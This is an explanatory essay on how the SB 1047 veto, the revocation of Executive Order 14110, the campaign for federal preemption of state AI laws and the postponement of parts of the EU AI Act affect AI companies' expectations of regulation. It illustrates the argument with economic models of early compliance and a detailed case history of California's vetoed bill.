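# How vetoes, revocations and preemption fights affect the credibility of AI regulatory threats

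## What a regulatory threat is and which four reversals are at issue

A regulatory threat is the prospect that a government will impose binding rules or penalties on a company. Companies often respond well before any law obliges them to, and economists have studied why since the early 1990s, mostly in pollution control. For companies that build advanced AI, four reversals between September 2024 and July 2026 raised the practical question of what happens to money already spent on an expected rule when the government withdraws it. The governor of California vetoed an AI safety bill, a new US president cancelled his predecessor's executive order on AI, his administration and its allies in Congress set out to block state AI laws, and the European Union postponed part of its AI Act.

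The most important companies here are frontier developers, which train the most capable general AI models. Examples are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Far more companies only use AI or sell products that contain it, and some of the reversals concerned those companies more than the frontier developers.

### Reasons to act early

Early compliance means the steps a company takes before a rule binds it. The simplest motive is to be ready. The EU encourages early compliance through the AI Pact, which invites companies to meet the AI Act's key obligations voluntarily, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. Suppose the necessary work costs $4 million if a company does it in advance and $10 million if it rushes after the rule passes. A company that cares only about being ready should start now if it puts the chance of the rule above 40 per cent. If a veto then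 lowers that chance from 60 per cent to 20, the early work no longer makes financial sense, even though the rule would cost the company the same as before.

A company may also act early to soften the rule or prevent it. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, argued that firms restrain themselves so that consumers will not find it worthwhile to organise politically, and found that firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation grew. In the model in Suijs and Wielhouwer's *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, firms disclose more to investors when stricter disclosure rules are likely, but mostly just enough to deter those rules. Early compliance of this kind can therefore fall well short of what the rule would have required.

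The pressure a threat puts on a company depends in part on its credibility, meaning how likely the company thinks it is that the threatened rule will be adopted, kept and enforced. In the model in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004), more uncertainty about a threat sometimes reduced voluntary action and sometimes increased it. The paper contrasts this with what it describes as the prevailing view among economists and policymakers, that a less credible threat always produces less early compliance. If the model is right, a reversal could in principle either reduce or increase early compliance.

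A company also has to weigh more than credibility. Its expected constraint is the burden it thinks future rules will impose, given their likelihood, severity, timing, predictability and source. The source might be a state legislature, Washington or Brussels. It might also be a discretionary action, which is a government measure that targets a particular company without applying a standing AI rule known in advance. A reversal can lower one part of the expected constraint while leaving another unchanged or even raising it.

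### How governments undo a rule

A reversal is a veto, revocation, preemption attempt or postponement that undoes or delays an announced rule. The four have little in common legally, and some kinds of rule are much easier to undo than others.

California's governor can veto a bill that both houses of the legislature have passed, and the bill then dies unless two-thirds of each house vote to override. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) vetoed Senate Bill 1047 on 29 September 2024. The bill would have required developers of large AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. It never became law, so no company ever had any obligations under it. The veto removed only the prospect of regulation, and only part of that prospect, because Newsom added that California "will not abandon its responsibility" and left open the possibility of other legislation.

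An executive order is a written directive from the US president, usually to federal agencies. Congress does not vote on it. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a guide for the Congressional Research Service, explained that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on power delegated by Congress. Richards also called executive orders "impermanent", because a later president can generally revoke them with a new order. Ordinary agency regulations are harder to undo. A new administration can repeal them, but this can take a long time and must follow set procedures, according to *What Can President Trump “Undo”?, & More from CRS*, a digest from the Federation of American Scientists.

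President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Among many other things, it imposed reporting duties on developers of powerful models. President Trump revoked it just under fifteen months later, on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The revoking order, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), cancelled 78 earlier presidential actions, including orders on Covid vaccination requirements for federal workers and sanctions in the West Bank.

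Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, describes it as Congress overriding state laws with national standards. (Economists also say a company "preempts" a rule when it acts first to head it off, as in Lyon and Maxwell's title.) A moratorium bans states from enforcing or passing AI laws for a fixed period, whether or not a federal rule replaces those laws. The Senate struck a ten-year moratorium from a large budget bill on 1 July 2025 (Hung, 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*).

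The campaign to preempt state AI laws continued by other means. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, the Secretary of Commerce to identify "onerous" laws and withhold certain broadband funds from the states that had them, and White House advisers to draft a preempting statute. The order did not itself void any state law. Six months later, a Democrat and a Republican in the House had drafted a bill to preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Such attempts can matter even if they fail, because a company deciding whether to hire people to comply with a state law has to consider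 how long that law will last.

The state laws at stake differ in subject and in the firms they cover. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) mentions safety laws for AI developers in California and New York, and a Colorado law on the use of AI in decisions. The Colorado law mostly concerns firms other than AI developers.

An EU regulation binds companies directly in every member state, but its duties can start later than the date it enters into force. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its first bans applied from 2 February 2025, most of the rest was to apply from 2 August 2026, and the last parts a year after that. Companies therefore knew years in advance when their duties were due to start, and the EU could change those dates only by passing another law.

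The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU AI Act to delay its main duties for high-risk AI systems, the Act's term for AI in listed sensitive areas such as hiring, credit or medical devices. Those duties now begin in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of them would have begun. It did not delay the Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. These are the duties that bear most directly on frontier developers.

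| Reversal | Date | Who acted | What it undid or delayed | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto of SB 1047 | 29 September 2024 | Governor Newsom of California | A state bill on the safety of large AI models | Frontier developers |
| Revocation of Executive Order 14110 | 20 January 2025 | President Trump | The Biden administration's main order on AI | Federal agencies, and frontier developers through reporting duties |
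| Campaign to preempt state AI laws | From 2025 | President Trump and members of Congress | State AI laws, existing and future (attempted) | Both frontier developers and other firms |
| Postponement of parts of the EU AI Act | 8 July 2026 | European Parliament and Council | Duties for high-risk AI systems | Other firms |

These reversals may have changed what companies expected without doing harm. Newsom thought SB 1047 could give the public a false sense of security by singling out the largest models. Trump objected in his order to fifty different state regimes, which he said were hardest on start-ups. The EU's legislators gave a more practical reason, that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late. Someone who accepts these arguments can agree that the reversals weakened the threat of regulation and still support them.

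Shortly after the veto, Kohler and Klaus (2024) wrote in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that safety could not be left entirely to the discretion of private industry. They noted that many companies had promised to test their models before release although no law required it. A reversal puts those promises at risk if companies made them partly out of fear of legislation; otherwise, the reversals took away less than their critics suppose.

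### Why expectations are hard to measure

Outsiders cannot observe what a company expects, and what it says about its expectations is poor evidence because it usually wants something from the listener. A company gains by convincing legislators that a proposed rule would be expensive and that its own voluntary efforts are enough. It also has legal reasons to tell investors about any rule that might hurt the business, even one it thinks is unlikely.

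Conduct is harder to fake than words, but not much easier to interpret. A Stanford GSB article (2019) by a co-author of a study on the subject suggested that firms may go beyond existing rules to signal to citizens, activists and politicians that stricter ones are unnecessary. A developer could publish the same long and demanding safety policy because it expects a law and is preparing for it, because it thinks the law can still be stopped, or because it expects no law and wants to reassure its customers.

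Companies also have motives unrelated to fear of a rule. Lyon and Maxwell mention the wish to raise rivals' costs, and they give an example of firms acting without an obvious threat. In the early 2000s, 28 large companies in the Chicago Climate Exchange committed themselves to cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 4 per cent, while the Bush administration flatly rejected mandatory limits. AI developers also face lawsuits whatever happens to AI legislation. Tort law already requires them to take reasonable care that their products do not harm others, as Kohler and Klaus point out, and the veto of SB 1047 did not change that duty.

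California and New York passed their safety laws for developers in 2025, the same year the federal order was revoked and the preemption campaign began, so pressure from some states was rising while pressure from Washington fell. Models were also becoming far more capable, which gives a developer reason to rewrite its safety policy under any legal regime. If a developer changed its policy in the autumn of 2025, the date alone is not enough to tell which of these caused the change.

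Expectations also keep changing after a reversal. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged the day after the November 2026 US midterm elections that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. A developer that dismissed the prospect of federal regulation in early 2025 may well have changed its mind by then.

The documents that would settle much of this, such as compliance budgets, legal advice and board papers, rarely become public, so researchers use proxies. Maxwell and his co-authors, for example, used membership of conservation groups to represent the threat of regulation that chemical polluters faced. Membership is a reasonable measure of political pressure, but using it this way assumes that the firms noticed the pressure and believed the threat.

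The remaining evidence is indirect, and each kind has its own weakness. Economic theory can show how a company should respond to a doubtful rule, given assumptions about its costs and motives, but not which assumptions fit a particular developer. Case records (bills, orders, votes and official explanations) show what governments did and when, and therefore what a company could have known at the time, but they provide little evidence of what it concluded.

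To judge how credible companies find a regulatory threat, one has to look at what the companies themselves do. They publish dated versions of their safety frameworks, the policies on how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models, so the wording can be compared before and after a reversal. Filings to investors, submissions to legislators and election spending are also useful evidence, because a company that pays to stop a law presumably thinks the law could pass. But one can't tell from the spending whether the company put the odds at one in ten or nine in ten.

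Statistical studies come closest to isolating the effect of a threat, because they compare many firms that faced stronger and weaker threats. Most of the good ones concern other industries. The method is hard to apply to AI because there are only a handful of frontier developers and four reversals, one of which mainly concerned firms other than those developers.

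## Theory: how a company responds to a rule that may or may not come

### When preparing pays

Preparing for a possible rule costs a company c now, whether or not the rule comes later. If the rule does come, which has probability p, an unprepared company loses L. If preparing removes the whole loss, and the company has no other reason to do the work, it should prepare when p × L is greater than c.

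Suppose preparing for a rule costs a company $10 million, and being unprepared when the rule takes effect costs it $30 million in fines, rushed engineering and products withdrawn from sale. If the rule has a 60 per cent chance of taking effect, the expected loss from not preparing is $18 million, so the company prepares. If a reversal cuts the chance to 25 per cent, the expected loss falls to $7.5 million and the company stops preparing. Its decision changes at a chance of one in three, where the expected loss equals the cost of preparing. A reversal that cut the chance from 90 per cent to 40 per cent would therefore not change its decision, although the threat would have lost more than half its credibility.

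The company calculates p by multiplying the chances of adoption, survival and enforcement. If enforcement is certain, an 80 per cent chance of adoption and a 75 per cent chance that the adopted rule survives until it binds give a p of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. If the regulator would enforce the rule only half the time, p drops to 0.3 and the expected loss of $9 million no longer justifies the work. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play a game in which the regulator chooses whether to enforce the rules, and enforcing them reduces its payoff. Safe development reduces a developer's payoff by 0.5, while punishment, which happens only if the regulator enforces the rules, reduces it by 1.5. A developer whose users trust it either way therefore gains from complying only if it puts the chance of enforcement above one in three, the same threshold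 as in the example.

Most AI companies sell in more than one place. Suppose the company that stopped preparing at 25 per cent also faces a 30 per cent chance of a similar rule in a second jurisdiction. Neither threat is enough on its own to make it prepare, since even 30 per cent of $30 million is only $9 million. But if the two are independent, the chance of at least one rule is 1 − (0.75 × 0.7) = 0.475. The expected loss is then $14.25 million, and the company prepares again. A veto in one state may therefore have little effect on a company that expects much the same rule from somewhere else.

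This works only if one set of preparations satisfies both rules and the two rules are independent. Independence is doubtful if legislators in both places respond to the same events and hear from the same lobbyists. In the extreme case, the less likely rule comes only if the likelier one does, so the chance of at least one is 30 per cent and the company does not prepare.

If a single rule with a 60 per cent chance of coming is postponed by two years, the company will usually give less weight to the loss, partly because money now is worth more than money later and partly because its products may have changed by then. With a steep discount that weights each year at 0.7, the expected loss is $18 million × 0.7 × 0.7, or about $8.8 million, and the company stops preparing. At 0.9 a year, the expected loss would be $14.6 million and the work would continue. Even the company using 0.7 would resume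 preparing after one year, because with one year left the expected loss would have risen to $12.6 million. A postponement on its own therefore at most delays preparation, unless the company takes it as a sign that the rule will never come.

### The value of waiting

Now suppose the company can wait a year to learn whether the rule is coming and still prepare then, for $12 million, because hurried work costs more. Waiting costs $12 million in 60 per cent of cases and nothing in the rest, or $7.2 million on average. Preparing now costs $10 million, so the company waits, even though the expected loss of $18 million is well above that cost.

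Unpredictability alone can produce this result. A rule that is certain to cost an unprepared company $18 million has the same expected loss as one with a 60 per cent chance of costing it $30 million. But a company facing the certain rule learns nothing by waiting, so it prepares now for $10 million rather than later for $12 million.

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gave the general principle: a firm should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it would cost more than the information gained by waiting is worth. In the example, deferring adds $2 million to the bill in 60 per cent of cases, or $1.2 million on average. The information saves $10 million in the other 40 per cent, which is worth $4 million. (The earlier example of $4 million in advance or $10 million in a rush, with its threshold of 40 per cent, is the same calculation with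 different numbers.)

The effect can be large. Simulations in McDonald and Siegel's *The Value of Waiting to Invest* show that it may be optimal to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. The company here should start preparing at once only if the rule is more than 83 per cent likely. At 83 per cent, the expected loss is $25 million, two and a half times the cost of preparing.

All of this assumes that late preparation is still possible. If the work takes longer than the notice the company gets, waiting exposes it to the full expected loss of $18 million, and it should prepare now. If late preparation sometimes succeeds and failure means the $30 million loss, waiting is the better choice only if late preparation would succeed at least about three times in four. A developer can probably write a policy document in weeks, but building a team to test its models, or tightening security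 across the whole company, is likely to take much longer. Uncertainty should therefore delay policy documents more than it delays testing teams or security work.

In Stokey's model of a firm that expects a one-time change in tax policy, the firm stops investing until it knows the outcome, then investment booms temporarily as it carries out the projects it had put off. So if companies do little to prepare before a vote on an AI bill, that is weak evidence that they expect it to fail, because they may take the bill seriously and be waiting for the result.

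A series of reversals could discourage companies from preparing more than one final decision would, since they always have more news to wait for. Rodrik (1989), in *Policy Uncertainty and Private Investment in Developing Countries*, argued that even moderate policy uncertainty can act as a "hefty tax on investment", and that sensible reforms may do harm if people doubt they will last. There is evidence of such effects outside developing countries too. Gavriilidis, Kanzig and colleagues (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty*, separated uncertainty from stringency and found that uncertainty by itself reduced investment. Both sides of the debate over state AI laws can use this argument. Opponents of the laws say companies can't plan around fifty legislatures, and their critics can reply that trying to cancel the laws makes planning even harder.

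### What a company learns from a veto

A reversal can also change what a company believes about the government behind it. Imagine that a government is either firm or yielding, and that the company starts with even odds. A firm government vetoes a safety bill with probability 0.2 and a yielding one with probability 0.8. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the probability that the government is firm after one veto:

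(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2

Suppose the next bill has an 80 per cent chance of becoming law under a firm government and a 20 per cent chance under a yielding one. Before the veto, the company would have put the chance at 50 per cent and the expected loss at $15 million, and would have prepared. After the veto, it puts the chance at 32 per cent and the expected loss at $9.6 million, so it stops preparing.

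But the government may have vetoed the bill because it was bad. If a firm government would have been as likely to veto it as a yielding one, the veto is no evidence about firmness and the odds stay even. Real vetoes are probably somewhere in between. If a company thinks there was an even chance that the bill was so flawed that any government would have vetoed it, the probability of firmness falls only to 0.4, the expected loss from the next bill is $13.2 million, and the company keeps preparing. A government can also regain credibility after a veto. In the example where one veto lowered the probability of firmness to 0.2, signing one comparable bill would bring it back to 0.5.

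Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a concession can make a party's earlier commitment look like a fraud and its next one hard to believe. The party therefore needs an "excuse", preferably a reinterpretation of the original commitment that the opponent finds persuasive. A veto message that objects to a bill's design and promises a better bill can serve as such an excuse, though it may also be sincere. The wording is of limited help to companies trying to judge its sincerity, because a governor who had given in to lobbying would have good reason to write the same message.

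### Why governments find it hard to commit

Schelling argued more broadly that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. In one of his examples, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him if he simply says that $16,000 is his limit. But if the buyer has made an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more, the seller can see that any higher price would bring his total cost above $20,000. The bet works as long as the seller can't persuade the third party to release the buyer from it.

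Schelling applied this to governments too. American negotiators are more convincing when Congress has fixed their position by law than when they are free to make any deal, provided Congress will not meet again in time to change the law. By this standard, an executive order is a weaker commitment than a statute.

Carrying out some threats would also hurt the party that made them. Schelling thought such threats ineffectual unless that party could show that it would have an incentive to follow through. A threat of strict AI rules may be of this kind if the government fears losing investment or falling behind another country. The government might still have an incentive to follow through if it expects to deal with the same companies for many years and wants them to believe its next threat.

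Kydland and Prescott (1977) argue in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that even for a government with steady aims and full information, the best plan to announce today may no longer be the best thing to do when the time comes. They called this inconsistency, and economists now usually call it time inconsistency. For example, a government wants inventors to expect patent protection, but once an invention exists, the public would be better off if everyone could copy it freely. If governments decided each case on that basis, far fewer people would bother to invent. The best plan takes account of how a later policy affects what people do beforehand, but a government that chooses afresh at each date ignores that effect because people have already acted.

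AI rules can have the same structure. Announcing a strict rule gets companies to build safeguards. Once the safeguards are in place, enforcing the rule has costs but adds less benefit, so the government is tempted to relax it. Companies that foresee this have less reason to build the safeguards.

Kydland and Prescott's other example was a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody build. People know that the government will put up dams to protect them if enough of them build there, so they build. Something similar could happen to the starting date of an AI rule. Suppose the government has an 80 per cent chance of keeping the date if most companies are ready, and a 20 per cent chance if few are. A company that expects the others to prepare faces an expected loss of $24 million if it doesn't, so it prepares too. If it expects them not to prepare, its expected loss is only $6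 million, so it does nothing. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, and the government may end up postponing a rule largely because companies thought it would.

Withdrawing a bad rule can be worth the loss of credibility. Kydland and Prescott's case for binding rules is strongest when the original plan was good, and legislators may well discover, between drafting an AI rule and enforcing it, that they misjudged the technology.

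### Self-regulation that heads off a law

Companies can also influence the likelihood of a rule. *Pricing by the Firm Under Regulatory Threat* (Glazer and McMillan, 1992) models a firm that holds its price below the most profitable level to reduce the risk of regulation. *Self-Regulation Under Asymmetric Cost Information* (Saglam, 2018) explains the mechanism. Every legislator gains if somebody proposes a bill to regulate the firm, but proposing one takes time and effort, so each would rather leave it to a colleague.

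If two legislators each value regulation at 100 and proposing a bill costs the proposer 40, each proposes one with probability 0.6, and the chance of at least one bill is 84 per cent. If the firm lowers its price so that regulation is worth only 50 to each legislator, the chance falls to 36 per cent. An AI developer's safety policy could likewise make a law less likely if it persuades legislators that the law would add little. Saglam also found that a firm with very high costs may charge less under the threat of regulation than it would have to charge if regulated.

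In Lyon and Maxwell's model, the pressure comes from campaigners. An industry decides how much to do voluntarily, then a pressure group decides whether to pay for a campaign. If it does, a law passes with a fixed probability. The industry needs to do only enough that a campaign isn't worth its cost to the group. The more likely a campaign is to produce a law, the more the industry has to do. The table gives three cases calculated from their formulas for a fairly cheap campaign (0.05 in their units), with the effort and cost that the law would impose both set at 100.

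| Chance that a campaign produces a law | Voluntary effort that prevents the campaign | Cost of that effort | Expected cost of doing nothing | Industry's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 33 | 11 | 15 | Acts voluntarily |
| 50% | 80 | 64 | 50 | Does nothing |
| 90% | 89 | 79 | 90 | Acts voluntarily |

If the chance of a law is 15 per cent, a modest voluntary effort satisfies the campaigners and costs the industry less than the risk of the law. At 50 per cent, the campaigners want so much that the industry would rather risk the law. At 90 per cent, the law is likely enough to justify the industry doing most of what it would require. So a reversal that cuts the chance from 90 per cent to 50 ends voluntary action, but a cut from 50 to 15 restarts it at a third of the legal standard.

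A strong threat can also produce weak self-regulation. If the campaign costs four times as much, the industry can prevent the campaign with 56 per cent of the effort the law would require, even though the law would have a 90 per cent chance of passing. Maxwell and colleagues contrasted companies that keep consumers out of politics by leaving them better off with established firms that keep rivals out of a market by making entry less rewarding. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reported experiments in which relatively modest voluntary programmes dissuaded voters, activists and officials from seeking stricter rules.

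Lyon and Maxwell's finding that uncertainty can raise or lower voluntary effort comes from a different part of the model, where the industry does not know how much a campaign would cost the pressure group. In simulations with expensive campaigns, greater uncertainty raised effort from 0.32 to 0.37, against a legal standard of 0.5, because the industry chose to guard against an unusually determined group. With cheap campaigns, guarding against such a group cost too much to be worthwhile, and effort fell from 0.45 to 0.39. Applying the result to AI would require knowing how expensive it is to campaign for an AI law and whether developers act together, as the model assumes. A handful of frontier developers might act together, though each would be tempted to let the others pay.

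A company can also lobby to make a rule less likely, which is most worthwhile when lobbying can greatly reduce the chance of the rule. Suppose the company in the earlier example, which faces a 60 per cent chance of the rule, can cut that to 20 per cent with $3 million of lobbying. If it lobbies and doesn't prepare, its expected loss from the rule is $6 million, which brings the total to $9 million. That is cheaper than preparing, which costs $10 million. If the same lobbying would cut the chance only to 50 per cent, the total is $18 million, and the company prepares instead. A company that has watched a bill fail after heavy lobbying may therefore move money from engineers to lobbyists, even if it thinks the next bill is initially as likely to become law as the last one was.

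A threat of legislation can still be useful even if lobbying might defeat the law. Matthieu Glachant's *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* treats the likelihood of a law as the outcome of a contest between a green lobby and a polluters' lobby. In that model, a voluntary agreement emerges that improves welfare and is more efficient than the pollution quota the law would have imposed.

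### When a rule helps the companies it binds

Companies sometimes ask for regulation, which would be odd if rules could only hurt them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) suggests a possible reason, based on how companies build AI products in stages. In its model, a developer first invests in the safety of a general-purpose AI system. A specialist, such as a firm that adapts the system for medical screening, can then make it safer. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with the final level of safety, but each extra unit of safety costs more than the one before.

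In the simplest version, with equal shares and no regulation, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. Each makes a profit of 0.1875. Suppose a regulator then requires the specialist to reach at least 0.49, just below the level the two had already reached. The developer now invests nothing, because the specialist has to meet the standard anyway. Safety falls to 0.49, the developer's profit rises to 0.245 and the specialist's falls almost to zero. With these values, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe, by up to a quarter. Laufer and his co-authors proved that for any division of revenue that gives both a share, some weak rule for the specialist alone will backfire.

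A stronger rule for both companies has the opposite effect. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the specialist 1.0, safety doubles and each company makes 0.25, more than it made without any rule. The companies could not have relied on a private promise, because once the developer had paid for its part, the specialist would have earned more by stopping at 0.75. The rule acts as a commitment device that lets each company count on the other.

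This model assumes that the rules are certain and the penalties strict, so it does not directly cover a rule that may never come. It does suggest that a developer would have less reason to welcome its own duty if it thought the government might drop the specialist's. It also suggests that the effect of a reversal depends on which duties it removes. Dropping developers' duties while keeping weak ones for the specialists that adapt their models would create the arrangement that backfires. The EU's postponement instead left the developers' duties in place.

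### Five things a reversal can change

The constraint a company expects from future rules has five parts: likelihood, severity, timing, source and predictability. A reversal can change any of them. Credibility measures likelihood. Severity is how much a rule would cost the company, and predictability is how well the company can tell in advance what it will have to do.

Weakening a rule can reduce a company's preparation in the same way as making the rule less likely. If amendments halve the loss from being unprepared to $15 million, a 60 per cent chance of the rule gives an expected loss of $9 million, and the company stops preparing. An outsider who sees only that it stopped can't tell whether the rule became weaker or less likely.

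The source of the threat matters because companies prepare for particular rules. A reporting system built for one state's law may be useful under a similar federal law. It probably offers much less protection against a discretionary action, whose terms the company can't read beforehand. If preparation would remove only a third of an $18 million expected loss, it is worth $6 million, which is less than it costs. The company may then prepare less even though it is as worried about the government as before.

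The parts can also move in opposite directions. Suppose Congress replaces an uncertain state rule with a certain but milder federal one that would cost an unprepared company $12 million. A company that had been waiting to learn what would happen to the state rule now has no reason to wait, so it spends the $10 million at once to prepare for the weaker rule.

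## The veto of California's SB 1047 and the laws that followed

### What the bill required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047 mainly for models that did not exist yet. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations if that computing power cost more than $100 million. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2024) noted that existing models fell below the computing threshold, but that the next generation would probably cross it. A company that further trained someone else's covered model would have been responsible for the result only if it spent more than $10 million on that training.

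SB 1047 focused on "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

Under SB 1047, before training began, the developer would have had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and write a safety and security protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and keep records that would let others repeat the tests. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such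 harm. It would also have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year.

The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 per cent for later violations. For a model just above the cost threshold, the maximum was about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The attorney general could also seek damages, or a court order against the company before any harm occurred. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, courts would consider the quality of its protocol and whether it had followed it, which gave companies a reason to write a better protocol than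 the minimum required.

Wiener had made large concessions by then. According to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for a group that sponsored the bill, amendments in August 2024 dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and removed the threat of perjury charges. They also removed civil penalties for violations that neither caused harm nor posed an imminent threat of it. Developers now had to take "reasonable care", which tort law already required, rather than give "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. In return, they had to publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions, instead of sending them only to the regulator, as in earlier drafts.

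### What the companies asked for

OpenAI and Anthropic set out their positions on 21 August 2024. OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that it opposed the bill because frontier models raised national security questions, which federal agencies were better equipped to handle. It argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that SB 1047 would lead engineers to leave California. It supported President Biden's executive order and several bills in Congress, and offered to work with states on narrower subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

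Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI objected to enforcement by state agencies but not to the audits, the shutdown requirement or the size of the penalties. Its letter is consistent with two motives. OpenAI may have expected Congress to act and wanted to avoid complying with both state and federal laws. It may equally have expected Congress to do nothing and asked for a federal law in order to avoid regulation altogether.

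Google and Meta also opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). ThePrint reported that Meta warned the bill could make California unfavourable to AI development.

Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It placed the new text about halfway between the original bill and the version it had requested. Anthropic considered compliance feasible, partly because the protocols the bill required resembled policies that it, Google and OpenAI already had. It particularly valued the duty to be honest about those policies, since nothing prevented companies from making misleading statements about their own tests. It still disliked the attorney general's power to go to court before any harm had occurred,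 and it thought the deadline for reporting incidents was too short.

Before the governor decided on SB 1047, Anthropic told him that it expected California to be "grappling with how to regulate AI technology for years to come", whatever happened to the bill. It also doubted that Congress would act in time. So at least one frontier developer expected the threat of regulation to outlast the bill. Anthropic wanted some law of this kind, which gave it a reason to say this, but the prediction turned out to be correct.

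### Newsom's reasons

Newsom's veto message contained several objections, and a developer deciding whether to keep preparing could draw different conclusions from each.

Newsom's best-known objection was that the bill regulated models by size. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, or more so. Taken literally, this implied a different, broader law that would cover small developers SB 1047 did not.

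He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions". This complaint also pointed to a different law, but one that would weigh at least as heavily on the hospitals, banks and employers that use AI. It was close to a promise that a company like OpenAI would face no such law.

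Newsom's demand for evidence was in effect a postponement. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do, and he mentioned work under way at the US AI Safety Institute and in his own agencies. He didn't set a date or say how much evidence would be enough, so a company could reasonably have expected the delay to last anywhere from one year to ten.

Newsom's concern about innovation was the reason most likely to block any strict bill. He began his veto message by noting that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against curtailing innovation. A later bill with better evidence and a better definition of risk would still face that objection, and companies could again threaten to leave the state.

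Newsom disagreed with OpenAI, however, about the role of the states. He rejected the idea that California had no role in regulating the national security risks of AI, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He also insisted on safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors". Those were the core of SB 1047, so this part of the message was the best evidence that a similar law might follow.

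Newsom's conduct was just as hard to interpret. He signed 17 other AI bills that year, according to KQED's *California Blinks*, so he was willing to regulate AI in some form. But two of the three experts he appointed to advise on a replacement for SB 1047, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, had opposed the bill, according to Communications of the ACM's *California's AI Act Vetoed*. Newsom could have asked for a more comprehensive bill while SB 1047 was in the legislature, but Wiener told KQED that the governor's office did not engage with his during that time.

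Prediction markets provide one of the few numerical records of how likely people thought the bill was to become law. According to the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, the odds on Polymarket fell from 46 per cent to 20 per cent on 17 September. He connected the fall with remarks by Newsom about the bill's "chilling effect". More than half of the drop from 46 per cent to zero therefore came twelve days before the veto. The odds reflect the expectations of bettors rather than developers, but developers could see them, and some were lobbying the governor's office at the time.

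Mowshowitz also found no substantial movement in the share prices of the big technology companies, either on that day or on the first trading day after the veto. He concluded that the bill could not have been a serious threat to the industry. The share prices are convincing evidence against the predictions of ruin, but they are less useful for measuring compliance costs, because a penalty of $10 million or $30 million would hardly affect the share price of a company worth more than a trillion dollars. OpenAI and Anthropic, which the bill would have affected most, had no publicly traded shares.

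### How people read the veto

Leicht's *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto* was pessimistic, chiefly about how policymakers outside California would react. If California, which has a reputation for regulation and is home to most of the industry, would not enact a modest safety bill, other governments might conclude that they could not risk one. They might also doubt that California would help enforce their rules against companies based there. Leicht thought the veto had damaged the case for regulating by computing power, since any future opponent could quote Newsom against it. He also expected every later bill to be harder to pass, because the fight had organised an opposition that barely existed before.

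Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, told KQED that the veto signalled to Silicon Valley companies that "probably nobody's going to make them fix it".

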